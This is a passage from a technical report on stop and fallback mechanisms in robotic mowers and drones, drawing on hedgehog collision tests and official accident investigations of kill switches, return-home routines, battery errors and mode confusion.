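It is harder to tell which sensors work best, because each model has its own mix of sensors, blades and wheels, and 18 models are too few to separate their effects. Mowers with dedicated collision sensors wounded the carcass in 31 of 80 tests, while those that detect a collision from the current in their wheel motors did so in 14 of 100. Mowers with fixed blades did worse than those with blades that fold away on impact.

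Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, tested 19 models, including some tested earlier, and combined the results with those from the earlier tests. After they allowed for differences between models, no technical feature clearly predicted injury, so a buyer can't judge a mower's safety from the sensors listed on the box.

One mower in the second study turned away before touching the carcass, but drove over it when the researchers repeated the test. They suspect that the mower had detected one of their cameras the first time. The newer models generally did less harm. Husqvarna and STIHL supplied mowers for the study, and 17 of the 19 models were tested at Husqvarna's headquarters, so a repeat by a laboratory with no link to a manufacturer would be useful.

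### A proposed standard test

Rasmussen and colleagues used these results to design a standard test with two sizes of dummy hedgehog, one 7 centimetres tall and the other at least 10. A mower would approach each dummy 60 times, 20 in each of three positions. It would earn a "safe for hedgehogs" label only if it touched the dummy lightly or not at all in every trial. Driving over a dummy even once would rule out the label, and a single injury would fail the mower outright.

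The number of trials matters because a dangerous mower can pass a short test by luck. If a mower injures a hedgehog in a fraction *p* of collisions, its chance of completing *n* trials without an injury is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A mower that injures one in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten trials, roughly the number each model had in the original studies. Its chance of passing 60 is about 0.2%. Rarer failures are still hard to detect, since a mower that injures one hedgehog in a hundred would pass 60 trials 55% of the time.

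The researchers proposed adding the test to the European mower standard once others had validated it. The dummies also need checking, because manufacturers might tune their sensors to detect a dummy that differs from a real animal. Carcasses differ from live animals too, since they can't curl up or run away. A live hedgehog can run at up to 50 metres per minute, faster than any Husqvarna mower, but in separate trials with a disarmed mower some hedgehogs didn't run away.

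Rasmussen and colleagues could not estimate how often hedgehogs and mowers meet in real gardens. In the meantime, they advise owners to run mowers only in daylight, when hedgehogs are usually asleep, and to check the lawn first. Both steps reduce encounters without relying on the mower's sensors.

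## Accident investigations: stop and return commands that had no effect

Stop and return commands also fail on real aircraft. At Goodwood in southern England in July 2019, a crew tried to cut the motors of a 95 kg drone, but it climbed to about 8,000 feet. At Mount Disappointment in Australia in October 2016, a drone lost its radio link and its software correctly started a return, but the drone hovered until its wiring failed. Neither accident injured anyone. Official investigators examined both and found faults simple enough to trace step by step.

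### The kill switch at Goodwood

The Airspeeder Mk II was a radio-controlled quadcopter 3 metres long, a three-quarter-size version of a racing aircraft that the Australian company Alauda planned to build for human pilots. Alauda brought two to Goodwood Aerodrome to fly in front of about 200 guests. According to AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), one landed hard on 3 July after a faulty battery connection cut its power. The crew moved its control box into the other drone without inspecting the box in detail, and flew that drone the next day.

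The operators tested the kill switch before take-off, and it worked. About 65 seconds into the flight, the drone was turning and climbing when it levelled off without a command from the pilot. He told the maintenance controller beside him, who tried the kill switch, but the drone kept flying. It climbed for more than four minutes, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran down and it fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses. It hit the ground with about 24,800 joules of energy, about 310 times the 80-joule threshold at which EU rules start to bar drones from flying over uninvolved people.

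The drone climbed because Alauda had programmed it to level itself and hold its last throttle setting if it lost the link, and that setting was high enough to make it climb. Alauda wanted to keep the drone stable while the pilot tried to regain contact. In its safety case, the document it submitted to get permission to fly, Alauda said the drone would "lose altitude gradually and crash land". The AAIB pointed out that this was true only once the battery was empty, which could take 8 minutes. The drone had no satellite positioning, so it could not return home, and the kill switch was the only backup.

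To use the kill switch, someone had to type a command into a laptop. A small transmitter hanging from the laptop by its USB cable sent the command to a receiver on the drone. The receiver had its own battery and used a different frequency from the pilot's controls. When it received the command, it opened a relay, an electrically operated switch, to cut power to the flight controller. Without commands from the flight controller, the motors would stop.

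Alauda had wired the relay as "normally closed", so it let current through unless something actively opened it. If the kill switch's battery died or one of its wires broke, the flight controller would keep its power and the drone would keep flying. Alauda chose this so that a broken kill switch would not bring down a working drone. But it also meant the kill switch needed power, an intact circuit and a radio signal to stop the drone.

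The crew could not tell whether the switch worked until someone tried to use it, because the link ran in one direction only and the receiver could not report its condition. Alauda had also built the circuit on a prototyping board, and a break in any one of several loose wires would have disabled it.

The pre-flight test showed that the switch worked on the ground, but not that its signal would reach the drone throughout the display. The crew had surveyed radio reception the day before by carrying the control box to the edges of the flight area. However, they measured only the pilot's link, with the box outside the drone's aluminium frame, which might have blocked some of the signal.

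### What the investigators could not establish

The drone carried no flight recorder, and the AAIB could not determine why the control link failed, though it considered radio interference or a fault in the onboard electronics likely. The pilot's transmitter was set to 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of the power Alauda had used in Australia, and to a frequency that the UK did not permit for airborne use.

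The reason the kill switch failed is also uncertain. When investigators examined it, its relay and a battery lead had come off the circuit board, possibly in the crash. After these were reattached, the switch worked every time. The 2021 report gives no definite cause, but AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document* (2025) says that the drone's only safety system probably failed because of a lost signal. The criticism of the design applies in either case, because a lost signal or a broken circuit would have left the drone flying and the crew unaware of the fault.

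In a report submitted 48 days after the accident, Alauda initially said the crew had chosen not to use the kill switch because the drone was over the crowd. Its chief pilot later confirmed to the AAIB that this was incorrect. An incident database based on the company's report would have recorded a cautious decision instead of a failed stop command.

Even if the kill switch had worked, the crew might not have had time to use it to protect the guests. A 45-metre buffer separated the display area from the zone around the viewing platform, and the platform was 30 metres beyond the buffer. At the permitted limits of 20 metres in height and 11 m/s, the drone would travel 22 metres horizontally while falling. If it left the display area towards the guests at that speed, the crew would have 2.1 seconds to react before it could land beyond the buffer, and 4.8 seconds before it could hit the platform.

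In that time the pilot had to recognise the problem and tell his colleague, who then had to type the command. Alauda's written procedure was slower still, because it required the pilot to announce the lost signal by radio, let the spotters clear people away and try to reconnect before calling for the kill switch. The drone also flew at up to 25 m/s, more than twice the permitted speed. Falling from 20 metres at that speed, it would have travelled 50 metres horizontally, farther than the width of the buffer.

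### Should a lost signal stop the motors?

The AAIB said that a "normally open" relay, which lets current through only while something holds it closed, would have been safer in this case. It also said that the drone should have cut its motors automatically as soon as it lost the control link. Both changes follow a common principle in machinery that a machine should need power or a signal to keep running rather than to stop.

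Rewiring the relay as normally open would stop the motors if the kill switch lost power, but not if it lost only its radio link, because its battery would still hold the relay closed. To cover that case, the ground transmitter would also have to send a heartbeat signal, and the receiver would have to open the relay when the signal stopped.

| What fails | Normally closed relay, as at Goodwood | Normally open relay | Normally open relay with a heartbeat |
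|---|---|---|---|
| The kill switch's battery | Drone flies on with no kill switch | Motors stop | Motors stop |
| The kill switch's radio link | Drone flies on with no kill switch | Drone flies on with no kill switch | Motors stop after a time-out |
| The relay, by sticking closed | Drone flies on with no kill switch | Drone flies on with no kill switch | Drone flies on with no kill switch |

If a drone cuts its motors when it stops receiving a heartbeat, a brief radio fault can make it fall. How often this happens depends on the time-out. Suppose the transmitter sends ten heartbeats a second and the drone misses one in ten at random. If three misses in a row cut the motors, the drone has about a 98% chance of falling during a seven-minute flight. If the motors cut out only after ten misses in a row, which is one second of silence, the chance is less than one in two million.

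A longer time-out lets the drone travel farther before it falls. From the moment the signal stops, a drone at speed *v* and height *h* covers

*v* (*T* + √(2*h*/*g*)),

where *T* is the time-out and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, ignoring air resistance. With a time-out of 1.5 seconds, the Airspeeder at its permitted speed and height would have come down within 39 metres, inside the buffer. At 25 m/s it would have covered 88 metres, enough to reach the viewing platform. An automatic cut-off therefore protects people only if the drone also keeps to its speed limit.

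The calculation also assumes that heartbeats go missing at random. Real radio faults often last much longer than random losses would, for example when a drone flies behind a building or into an antenna blind spot. A time-out short enough to contain a fast drone will expire during a fault lasting several minutes, so the designer has to decide whether it is acceptable for the drone to fall when that happens.

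Cutting power when the radio signal was lost made sense at Goodwood because the display area was supposed to be empty. The AAIB preferred a normally open relay on the explicit assumption that the drone was inside such an area. Over a town, the same design could drop 95 kg on someone because of a radio fault that would have cleared by itself. A drone that can navigate has better options there, such as hovering briefly and then returning home.

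ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes optional settings that combine the two approaches. They were written for a competition whose rules prioritize keeping the aircraft inside a set area over saving it. In the recommended competition setup, a plane that loses contact with its ground station circles for two minutes and then flies back to the airfield. If it has also lost satellite positioning, it can deliberately crash at once, because it can no longer be relied on to stay inside the boundary. It also crashes if it loses the signal from the pilot's handheld controller for 1.5 seconds.

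ArduPilot also uses heartbeats inside the aircraft. The autopilot can send one ten times a second to a separate failsafe board, and a second processor can end the flight if it loses contact with the main processor, for instance because the main software has crashed. A short wire is much less prone to interruption than a radio link, so a missing heartbeat inside the aircraft is better evidence of a serious fault.

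However, under these settings a stop command can also do nothing for another reason. The software crashes the plane only if the owner has set one parameter to 42, though 43 makes some aircraft land instead. With any other value, the software reports that the flight should end, but the plane flies on. This is useful for testing, but an owner who forgets to change the value afterwards will take off without a working termination system.

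### False stops

Stopping on a lost signal can destroy a working vehicle. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket four minutes after lift-off because a contractor's misconfigured ground equipment had briefly lost contact with it. The Los Angeles Times article *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017) reports the company's finding that the rocket had been on track to reach orbit. According to SpaceNews, data from Rocket Lab's receivers confirmed that the rocket was on its planned path at the time. The officials might not have needed to stop the flight if they had been able to check a second source of data in time.

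A system that waits for a stop signal can also stop by mistake. On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large US military drone worth $45 million, crashed after it picked up a termination signal broadcast from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, FlightGlobal reported. The manufacturer told the journalist Guy Norris that someone more than 250 km away was testing their own termination signal, and that the Global Hawk was flying high enough to receive it. Giving each aircraft its own coded stop command would prevent this kind of mistake.

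A heartbeat is also useful if it only warns the crew. If the kill-switch link fails while the pilot still has control, a pilot who knows the backup has gone can land normally, so the drone doesn't need to fall. If only the pilot's link fails, the crew can still use the kill switch. An automatic cut-off is needed only when both links have failed, which should happen much less often than either failure alone. The warning would require a two-way kill-switch link, and it would not have reached the crew at Goodwood if both links had failed at the same moment.

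### The return that lasted one second

*Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS* (2017), a short report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes the accident at Mount Disappointment. The drone had a proper return function. It took off vertically on four rotors and was supposed to change to forward flight, like an aeroplane, at about 300 feet. The operator had loaded new autopilot software the day before. The ground antenna sent a narrow beam, and the drone climbed above it into a blind spot.

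| Approximate time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 20 s | The drone loses its radio link |
| 1 min 22 s | Its software issues a command to return to the launch point and land |
| 1 min 23 s | A coding error issues a second command, which keeps the drone hovering |
| 6 min 20 s | The operator sends an abort command, then notices that the link is down |
| 6 min 50 s | The operator restores contact through a backup link, but cannot send the abort again |
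| 11 min | The wiring fails and the drone falls |

The ground station let the operator select the abort command only once, and the operator did so while the link was down. The operator had expected the ground station to keep sending the command until the drone acknowledged it. For about the last four minutes, the operator was in contact with the drone but had no suitable command left to send.

Being able to send the abort again might not have saved the drone because, according to the ATSB, the faulty command also prevented the operator from affecting the flight after the link came back. The ATSB describes its investigation as limited in scope, and the finding of a coding error comes from the manufacturer, so the evidence doesn't show how the two faults interacted.

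Hovering was dangerous for this drone. It normally changed to forward flight within a minute, so Lockheed Martin had designed the wiring to carry the power for vertical flight for 2 minutes and had tested it for 3. After 11 minutes, the heat melted the solder on the main power cable. The battery was not yet empty, so a low-battery landing might have come too late. A timer that made the drone land after 2 minutes of vertical flight would have addressed the wiring's limit, provided the faulty command could not block the timer too.

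### Making a stop command arrive and stay in force

The operator reasonably expected the ground station to keep repeating the abort. If it had sent the command every second, the drone would have received it almost as soon as the backup link came on. Commands such as "land" or "cut the motors" are safe to repeat because receiving them twice has the same effect as receiving them once. It would not be safe to repeat a command such as "descend 10 metres", because a drone might carry it out several times if its acknowledgments were getting lost.

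A repeated command can also arrive after the situation has changed. An operator might order a landing while the drone is over an empty field, but the drone might only regain contact and receive the order above a road. The ground station should show that a command is still pending and let the operator cancel it.

An acknowledgment of a stop command can mean that the drone has received the command, accepted it or carried it out, and only the last confirms that it has stopped. For example, in the pause fault that Liang and colleagues found in PX4, the display showed hold mode while the drone flew on. Measurements such as falling height or motor current would be better confirmation than a message that the software has changed mode.

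At Goodwood, the kill switch gave the crew no acknowledgment. When it worked in the ground test, it set off an alarm on the pilot's controller by cutting off the drone's signal. In the air, losing the control link would have set off the same alarm, so the crew had to watch the drone to tell whether the motors had stopped.

The Stalker's return command also needed protection from later commands. When several failsafe actions are triggered, PX4 takes the most severe, and it ranks a return above a hover. Under that rule, a mistaken request to hover should not have displaced the return, but the rule would help only if the faulty command had to pass through the code that enforces it. People should still be able to override a return, as the power-line accident at Kettering showed. In the Stalker, though, an automatic command displaced the return and also kept the operator from intervening.

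More training would probably not have saved either drone, although it might have helped the Stalker's operator notice the lost link sooner. El Safany and Bromfield (2025), in *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*, analysed 60 UK reports of accidents in which drones went out of control. In about 55% of cases the operator did not try to recover the drone, sometimes because there was no time or no warning. In about 20% the operator tried a return-home function or kill switch. Operators recovered only three of the 60 drones by any method. Like other accident records, these reports leave out drones that returned safely.

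### What changed after Goodwood

The AAIB made 15 recommendations after the Goodwood accident, most of them to the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which had given Alauda permission to fly. The CAA had known that the drone depended on its kill switch but had not inspected it. The AAIB asked the CAA to examine unfamiliar drones and watch a test flight before authorising them. The CAA agreed to do this for larger, custom-built drones like the Airspeeder, but said this could be impractical for others. Alauda retired the Mk II and said it had analysed how each part of its successor could fail.

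The AAIB also wanted operators to submit radio surveys for any safety system that depends on a radio link. In December 2021 the CAA replied that it was unlikely to accept a safety system that needs a radio signal to trigger it. An acceptable system would have to fail safe or trigger by itself when the link dropped. That policy would rule out a kill switch like Alauda's. A year later, however, the CAA formally answered the request for surveys with guidance advising operators to keep records. The AAIB judged this response "Not Adequate" because the CAA did not have to review the surveys before flights began. The CAA lists the recommendation as closed.

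Written European requirements for keeping drones inside their flight area are stricter. Under the rule reproduced in sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021), no single failure may take a drone beyond the ground risk buffer, the safety margin around its flight area. UK CAA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022) describes a system for ending a flight. The system must be reliable, and both it and the pilot's means of activating it must be independent of the autopilot.

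The Airspeeder's kill switch had its own battery, transmitter and frequency, but it wasn't fully independent of the flight controller because the two shared a box, which had been through a hard landing the day before. Suppose a control link fails on one flight in 1,000 and a kill switch fails on one in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen on one flight in 100,000. If one in ten control-link failures has a cause that also disables the kill switch, such as interference or a damaged box, both happen on about one flight in 9,000.

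A hidden fault also weakens the rule against single failures. If the kill switch has already failed unnoticed, losing the control link is enough for the drone to fly away. A design satisfies the rule in practice only if the crew can detect a broken backup before they need it.

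## Accident investigations: return and landing routines that led to the loss

A fallback action can start when it should, run as programmed and still end in the loss of the aircraft. Official investigations of such accidents point to four main causes. The stored home point may be wrong, or the software's estimate of the drone's state, such as its position or battery charge, may be wrong. The drone may no longer have the speed or power to complete the fallback. Or the operator may not know which flight mode is active, and therefore which commands will work. In most of these accidents the pilot already had an override, or had no time or radio link to use one, so making it easier to override the drone might not have prevented them.

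### A home point 1,200 km away

On 27 September 2016 a pilot was test-flying a Vapor 55, a 25 kg unmanned helicopter, at a beach in Ballina, New South Wales. After about seven minutes of manual flying the data link failed. Thirty seconds later the aircraft switched to its home mode and set off for a point in the Coral Sea about 1,200 km to the north, according to ATSB's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017). It did not respond to the pilot's joystick, and searchers never found it. (The report also says that the aircraft started home after 2 seconds, the design setting for manual flight, and does not explain the difference.)

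The mistake happened during planning. The pilot had loaded a picture of the area into the ground station and entered the coordinates of two markers on it, in the north-west and south-east. The south-eastern marker ended up with a latitude in the northern hemisphere, the software's default, which users can't change. The pilot then dragged icons for the home point and the waypoints onto the picture, where they appeared to be in the right places.

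The software worked out each icon's latitude from its position relative to the markers. If it did so in proportion, with one marker at about 28.8° south and the other at about 28.8° north, an icon a fraction *f* of the way down from the first marker had a latitude of

−28.8° + 57.6° × *f*,

where negative numbers are south of the equator. The recorded home point, at 17.2° south, would then have been a fifth of the way down. Any icon more than halfway down would have been in the northern hemisphere, as four of the waypoints were. The pilot said that he or she and an observer had checked the latitude and longitude of every waypoint before the flight.

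The error had no effect while the pilot flew by hand, because manual flight doesn't use the home point. The fallback was the first part of the system to use the wrong number, and it did so when the link was down. A simple check on the ground would have caught the error. The Vapor can fly for at most 60 minutes, so to reach its home point it would have had to average 1,200 km/h, close to the speed of sound. The ground station had a page showing the planned distance, but the operator's checklist did not include it. Software could compare that distance with how far the aircraft can fly and block takeoff if it is too far.

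The pilot had an override. The manufacturer said a "hold" or "manual" command from the laptop would have made the joystick work again. The pilot reported trying "hold" without success, but the ground station's data contain no record of the command. The command might not have reached the aircraft anyway. The last position the ground station recorded was only about 165 metres from the start, which suggests the link never came back.

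A wrong home point can also be hard to notice at the time. At a London building site in February 2020, a pilot with more than 1,000 hours of experience moved the take-off area after five flights and saw the new home point in the correct place on the screen, but the flight logs placed it outside the site. The drone became erratic during the first checks and hit a concrete structure. AAIB's *DJI Inspire 2* (2020) lists the wrong home point as a likely cause, together with poor satellite and compass signals. Poor satellite reception could also have produced the wrong home point, so this case is weaker evidence about home points than the Vapor case.

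### Landing because of a known software error

At 3.30 a.m. on 18 January 2018, a SkyRanger R60, the same model as the drone that later fell into the pond at Crawley, took off in Brixton, London. Its home point was correct, but a software error could make it treat its current position as home.

At about 50 metres the drone left the shelter of the surrounding buildings and began to drift. The controller displayed a strong-wind warning with two options, "Home and Land" and "Ignore". The pilot chose neither, so the drone started to return automatically. The error then made it land at once. By then it had drifted over a five-storey building and out of sight, and it lost its link as it descended. It hit the top of a tree and broke up on the ground about 30 metres from its take-off point.

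The manufacturer, Aeryon, had learned of the error on 23 December 2016. It completed a fix on 6 June 2017 but did not release it until 8 January 2018, ten days before the accident, according to AAIB's *Aeryon Skyranger R60, SR9112798* (2019). Aeryon knew of only one other case in operation and believed the error was rare enough to justify the delay. The error occurred only when a warning prompted the pilot to change or end the flight while the drone could not hold its position. Strong wind can cause both conditions, so they are not independent, and the error was most likely to appear in the weather where a pilot most needed the return function to work.

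The fix had been released, but this drone did not have it. The operator didn't own the aircraft, and the reseller that supplied it no longer represented Aeryon. The operator said it had no access to Aeryon's online updates, while Aeryon said the operator had an account. The operator had not heard of the error or the update. No regulator was checking the drone, because it was too light to need certification.

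The AAIB says that the pilot should have been able to take over manually if the drone had stayed in sight. He already had the authority to override it, but he could not see what it was doing and soon lost the link. Even a correct return might have failed, because the wind exceeded the drone's 65 km/h limit for about 20 seconds and the AAIB thought that flying home against it would have been difficult.

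### Batteries that showed charge they didn't have

Four DJI Matrice 210 drones fell to the ground in Britain between July and October 2018 because their batteries reported far more charge than they held. The low-battery fallbacks depended on the reported charge, so they did not start until the batteries were almost empty.

AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210* (2019) explains how the false readings arose. Because voltage is a poor guide to remaining charge, the M210's batteries counted the current flowing in and out:

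*S* = *S*₀ + (1/*C*) ∫ *I* d*t*,

where *S* is the state of charge, *S*₀ its starting value, *C* the battery's capacity and *I* the current flowing in. A battery in storage can produce a tiny voltage that its electronics misread as a charging current. The error is negligible in an hour but accumulates over months. The software had a correction for this, but the battery maker's default setting switched it off. DJI knew about the setting and left it alone because it expected the false current to be small.

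Suppose an 8 amp-hour battery goes into storage 40% full and registers a false charging current of one thousandth of an amp. After 100 days the count has risen by 2.4 amp-hours, or 30 percentage points, so the battery shows 70%. The charger then adds 30 points of real charge and stops at a displayed 100%, when the battery is only 70% full. In flight, a return set to start at a displayed 30% would begin just as the battery ran out.

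The M210 also monitored voltage as a backup, but its threshold for triggering a landing was so low that little power was left to land.

| Accident | Charge or flight time shown | Time from start of automatic landing to loss of power | Height at loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keith, 18 July | Too high (no figure given) | 17 s | 25 m |
| Tilbury, 4 September | 77% | About 6 s | 20 m |
| Manchester, 20 October | 12 min 9 s | Under 2.5 s | 47 m |
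| Ledbury, 26 October | 75% | Under 1 s | 4 m |

The Keith figures come from DJI's analysis, because someone had deleted the flight data before the AAIB asked for it. At Tilbury the pilot saw a battery error and pressed the home button, but the drone did not appear to respond and its motors stopped a few seconds later. No override could have restored the missing charge, so pilots needed an earlier warning, and even a careful pilot might not have got one from the screen. At Manchester one battery began the flight at 26.0 volts, close to full, and the other at 22.5. The app displayed the higher figure, according to AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210 RTK* (2019).

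In August 2018 DJI issued battery software meant to switch the correction on, but it didn't take effect on some batteries. The Tilbury, Manchester and Ledbury drones all had that version. In November DJI released an update that forced the correction on and gave the flight controller its own estimate of the charge. If the two estimates differed by more than 10% at the points where a return or landing might be due, the drone would return or land. Owners had to install the battery update on each set of batteries separately, and the manual did not mention that the batteries had their own software.

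A second battery estimate makes the fallback less likely to start too late, but acting on every disagreement between the estimates makes it more likely to start unnecessarily. An earlier M210 accident, in Jersey in December 2017, shows the harm a false low reading can do. The drone was showing 12 minutes of flight time when all four motors stopped at a height of 84 metres. They restarted about a second later, but the drone still crashed into a field. AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210* (2018) reports that the voltage had been high enough to keep flying, and that DJI knew of a software fault that could cut the motors when the system calculated that the charge was too low. A disagreement between two estimates justifies landing under power rather than stopping the motors.

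### An automatic landing that hit a bystander

On 5 December 2022 a pilot was surveying a building site at Garstang, near Preston in Lancashire, with a 1.1 kg DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise. The indicated battery level fell quickly from 95% to 88% during the first control checks, but 88% was enough for the job, so he carried on. He should have received a warning at 30%, but the first alert he received was for a critically low battery and an immediate landing, which DJI's design did not allow him to cancel.

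At first the pilot had limited sideways control and tried to steer towards a clear area. The drone flew erratically, came close to some unfinished houses and stopped responding. It dropped behind a stack of building materials, struck a site worker on the arm and fell to the ground. The worker was unhurt.

When a repair facility examined the battery, its built-in indicator showed 50–75% charge. The examiners found no defect in the battery or the drone, and the flight log contained no sign of lost power or control. AAIB's *DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise Zoom* (2023) could not determine why the drone had detected a rapid loss of charge or why it flew as it did.

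Critics of landings without a cancel button would cite this case, since the drone may well have had enough charge to fly back. A cancel button might have helped in the first few seconds, but it would have been useless once the drone stopped responding. The pilot also had no way to know that the warning was false, and cancelling a necessary landing could have dropped the drone onto a working building site. To override a reading safely, a person needs better information than the machine has, and here both relied on the same battery indicator. The AAIB suggests that there was a better opportunity earlier, when the fast drop in the battery reading during the control checks might have led the pilot to abandon the flight.

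### Cutting the motors before reaching the ground

The last step of a landing is to stop the motors, so a landing routine needs a reliable way to detect the ground. In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones on test flights cut power to their propellers at 217 and 183 feet, four minutes apart. Their lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had wrongly indicated that the drones were on the ground. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that a software update had made the sensors more prone to false readings in rain, and that the MK30 lacked a backup sensor fitted to the previous model.

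Vibration had a similar effect on an Aurora PAV, a test aircraft with eight lift motors, in June 2019. Its autopilot used a vibration threshold to detect contact with the ground, and engineers had set the threshold from earlier measurements. During an automatic landing, the aircraft shook harder than it had in those measurements. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the autopilot switched to its "ground" mode and slowed the rotors while the aircraft was still in the air.

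A human override would not help here, because an object falls 217 feet in less than four seconds, which leaves no time to use it. The software should instead require two different kinds of evidence before it stops the motors, such as a lidar reading and a height based on air pressure. Two lidars might not be enough, since the same rain could cause false readings in both.

### Too little speed to get home

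AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), the fullest investigation of a failed return, uses flight data to reconstruct a police drone flight over Poole, Dorset, on 19 November 2020. One of the M210's two batteries disconnected soon after take-off, probably because the pilot had not pushed it fully into place.

| Time after take-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 s | Battery 1 disconnects; its display freezes at 97%, and the software limits the drone's tilt |
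| 48 s | The calculated wind reaches 10 m/s (22 mph), and the screen advises "Fly with caution" |
| 1 min 11 s | The wind reaches 12 m/s (27 mph), the manufacturer's limit, and the same message appears |
| 6 min 37 s | With no input from the pilot, the drone is drifting downwind at 7 mph, 552 m away |
| 7 min | The return starts at 633 m but makes no headway |
| 8 min 28 s | The radio link fails at 806 m |
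| 10 min 5 s | With battery 2 at 23%, an automatic landing starts |
| 11 min 17 s | The motors stop; the drone has hit the wall of a house and come to rest on a balcony |

A drone like this moves forward by tilting, so a limit on tilt is also a limit on speed. At a steady speed and height, the forward part of its thrust is proportional to tan *θ*, where *θ* is the tilt, and air resistance grows roughly with the square of the speed. Its top speeds at two tilt angles are therefore related by

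*v*₂ = *v*₁ √(tan *θ*₂ / tan *θ*₁).

The manual gives a top speed of 35.8 mph at the normal tilt limit of 25°. The flight data suggest that the disconnected battery had reduced the limit to about 15°, at which the formula gives 27 mph. The formula closely matches the recorded flight. At 6 minutes 37 seconds the drone was tilted 13° into a 33 mph wind and drifting backwards at 7 mph, so its airspeed was 26 mph, and the formula gives 25 mph. The wind was mostly between 25 and 35 mph.

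DJI told the AAIB that the tilt limit, which had disabled another safeguard, was there for safety, presumably because one battery can't safely supply as much power as two. But neither the manual nor DJI's website mentioned the limit, and neither the pilot nor his force had heard of it. In response to the accident, CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme for aviation, asked in *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 5* (2022) whether manufacturers disclose enough about their control logic.

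The pilot had full manual control until the link failed, but the tilt limit on the automatic return also applied to his stick inputs. Overriding that limit might have saved the drone. The AAIB calculated that the drone would not have drifted away if it had been able to fly at 38 mph, the top speed on DJI's website. But the override might also have overloaded the only battery still working.

The pilot could have intervened more usefully by landing in the second minute, when the drone had already detected a lost battery and wind at the manufacturer's limit. According to DJI, the battery message included an instruction to land as soon as possible, but the pilot did not recall seeing those words. The messages made no sound and disappeared after a short time. The software had calculated that the total charge had dropped from 97% to 48%, but the screen didn't show that figure. The pilot saw only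 one battery at 97% and another draining quickly.

The software could also have acted sooner. Its wind estimate and the tilt limit it was applying were enough to work out that the drone could not get home. The drone could then have descended while the pilot could still see where it was going, instead of trying to return until the battery ran low. Wind is usually weaker near the ground, and the drone was drifting at only 3 mph at 232 feet. After the link failed, it was back up at 297 feet, perhaps because a return normally includes a climb.

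The AAIB asked DJI to tell pilots to land when the wind exceeds the limit, to add a sound to safety messages, and to describe the tilt limit in the manual. DJI replied that the M210 was long out of production and that changing its outdated apps would be technically very challenging. It did not respond to the request about the manual. By May 2024 the AAIB had closed all three recommendations as "Not Adequate", according to its *UAS DJI Matrice M210 Version 1 Safety Recommendation Document* (2024). DJI's replacement model, the M300, displays the wind speed and will not start its motors unless a clip holds the batteries in place.

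A failed sensor can also prevent a drone from returning. In Sydney in January 2021, electromagnetic interference disabled a drone's compass. The drone stopped responding to its pilot, accelerated to full speed and shattered a hotel window, and flying glass slightly injured a guest. The ATSB found that the compass failure had also disabled the automatic return that normally follows a lost link. The backup failed along with the pilot's control because both depended on the same compass.

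### Operators who did not know which mode was active

In one more attempt to bring the drone back, the Poole pilot switched to Sport Mode. His force's emergency procedure suggested doing this in strong wind and then starting a return, but he had already started the return, and the switch cancelled it. He pressed the return button again, and the observer tried from a second controller, but the return would not re-engage. The cancellation probably made no difference, because the drone was losing ground either way and the tilt limit applied in Sport Mode too. In a weaker wind, though, the same sequence could have cancelled a return that was working.

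Mode confusion occurs when an operator thinks a machine is in one mode when it is in another, and so gives commands that do nothing or have an unexpected effect. It was decisive in the loss of a drone at Wallsend, in north-east England, on 13 December 2019. A 12.8 kg DJI M600 Pro was starting an automatic survey when compass interference made it drop into a mode that keeps the aircraft level and at a constant height but lets it drift with the wind. The pilot pressed the return button several times, but nothing happened because the return function needs a working compass. Within about ten seconds the drone had drifted out of sight behind trees, and 75 seconds after the compass error it hit the roof of a house and fell into the garden.

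The drone stayed in radio contact throughout and would have responded to the joysticks, but nobody moved them, according to AAIB's *DJI M600 Pro* (2020). Some weeks earlier, the pilot had landed the same drone safely after it fell back to the same mode, but that time he was already steering with the joysticks. At Wallsend he was watching an automatic flight and had to realise within seconds that he now had to fly the drone himself. He and the observer had not practised for emergencies since their training in 2018, and the AAIB recommended that the CAA make operators practise routinely.

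Practice would help, and so would a screen that marked the return button as unavailable and told the pilot to use the sticks. But reading a screen takes the pilot's eyes off the drone. At Rugby in November 2021, a drone that had lost its heading reference displayed a message prompting its pilot to fly manually. The AAIB reported that the pilot, who was working without an observer, read that message and another and then could not find the drone in the sky again. A spoken warning would have let him keep watching it.

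Sometimes overriding an automatic return causes the accident. In August 2021 a workstation froze while a US Air Force crew was flying a Global Hawk, the same type of large military drone that crashed after a stray termination signal in 1999. The aircraft began a pre-programmed return to its base in North Dakota. The pilot failed to cut the frozen workstation's link to the aircraft, so the drone did not descend on schedule, arrived too high and went round for another approach. A second crew then took control and overrode the altitude instead of sending a new route. They did not notice that this left the drone about 4,000 feet too high at the start of its final approach. The $64 million aircraft overshot the runway and crashed in a farm field, according to the Air Force report that CHIRP reproduces. Both crews were highly trained and had a working override, but they did not accurately understand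 what the automatic return would do next.

Giving a second person an override adds a second set of controls that can be in the wrong position. In March 2025 a Phoenix Wings Orca delivery drone was approaching a landing site beside a hospital in Coventry when it shut down in the air and fell into a wood. The remote pilot and the safety pilot each had a controller, and the safety pilot's had been set to "disarm" since before take-off. The AAIB attributes the shutdown to the mismatch between the controllers combined with a software bug. The drone could have been designed not to take off until the controllers' settings matched.

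## Incident records and failures of whole fleets

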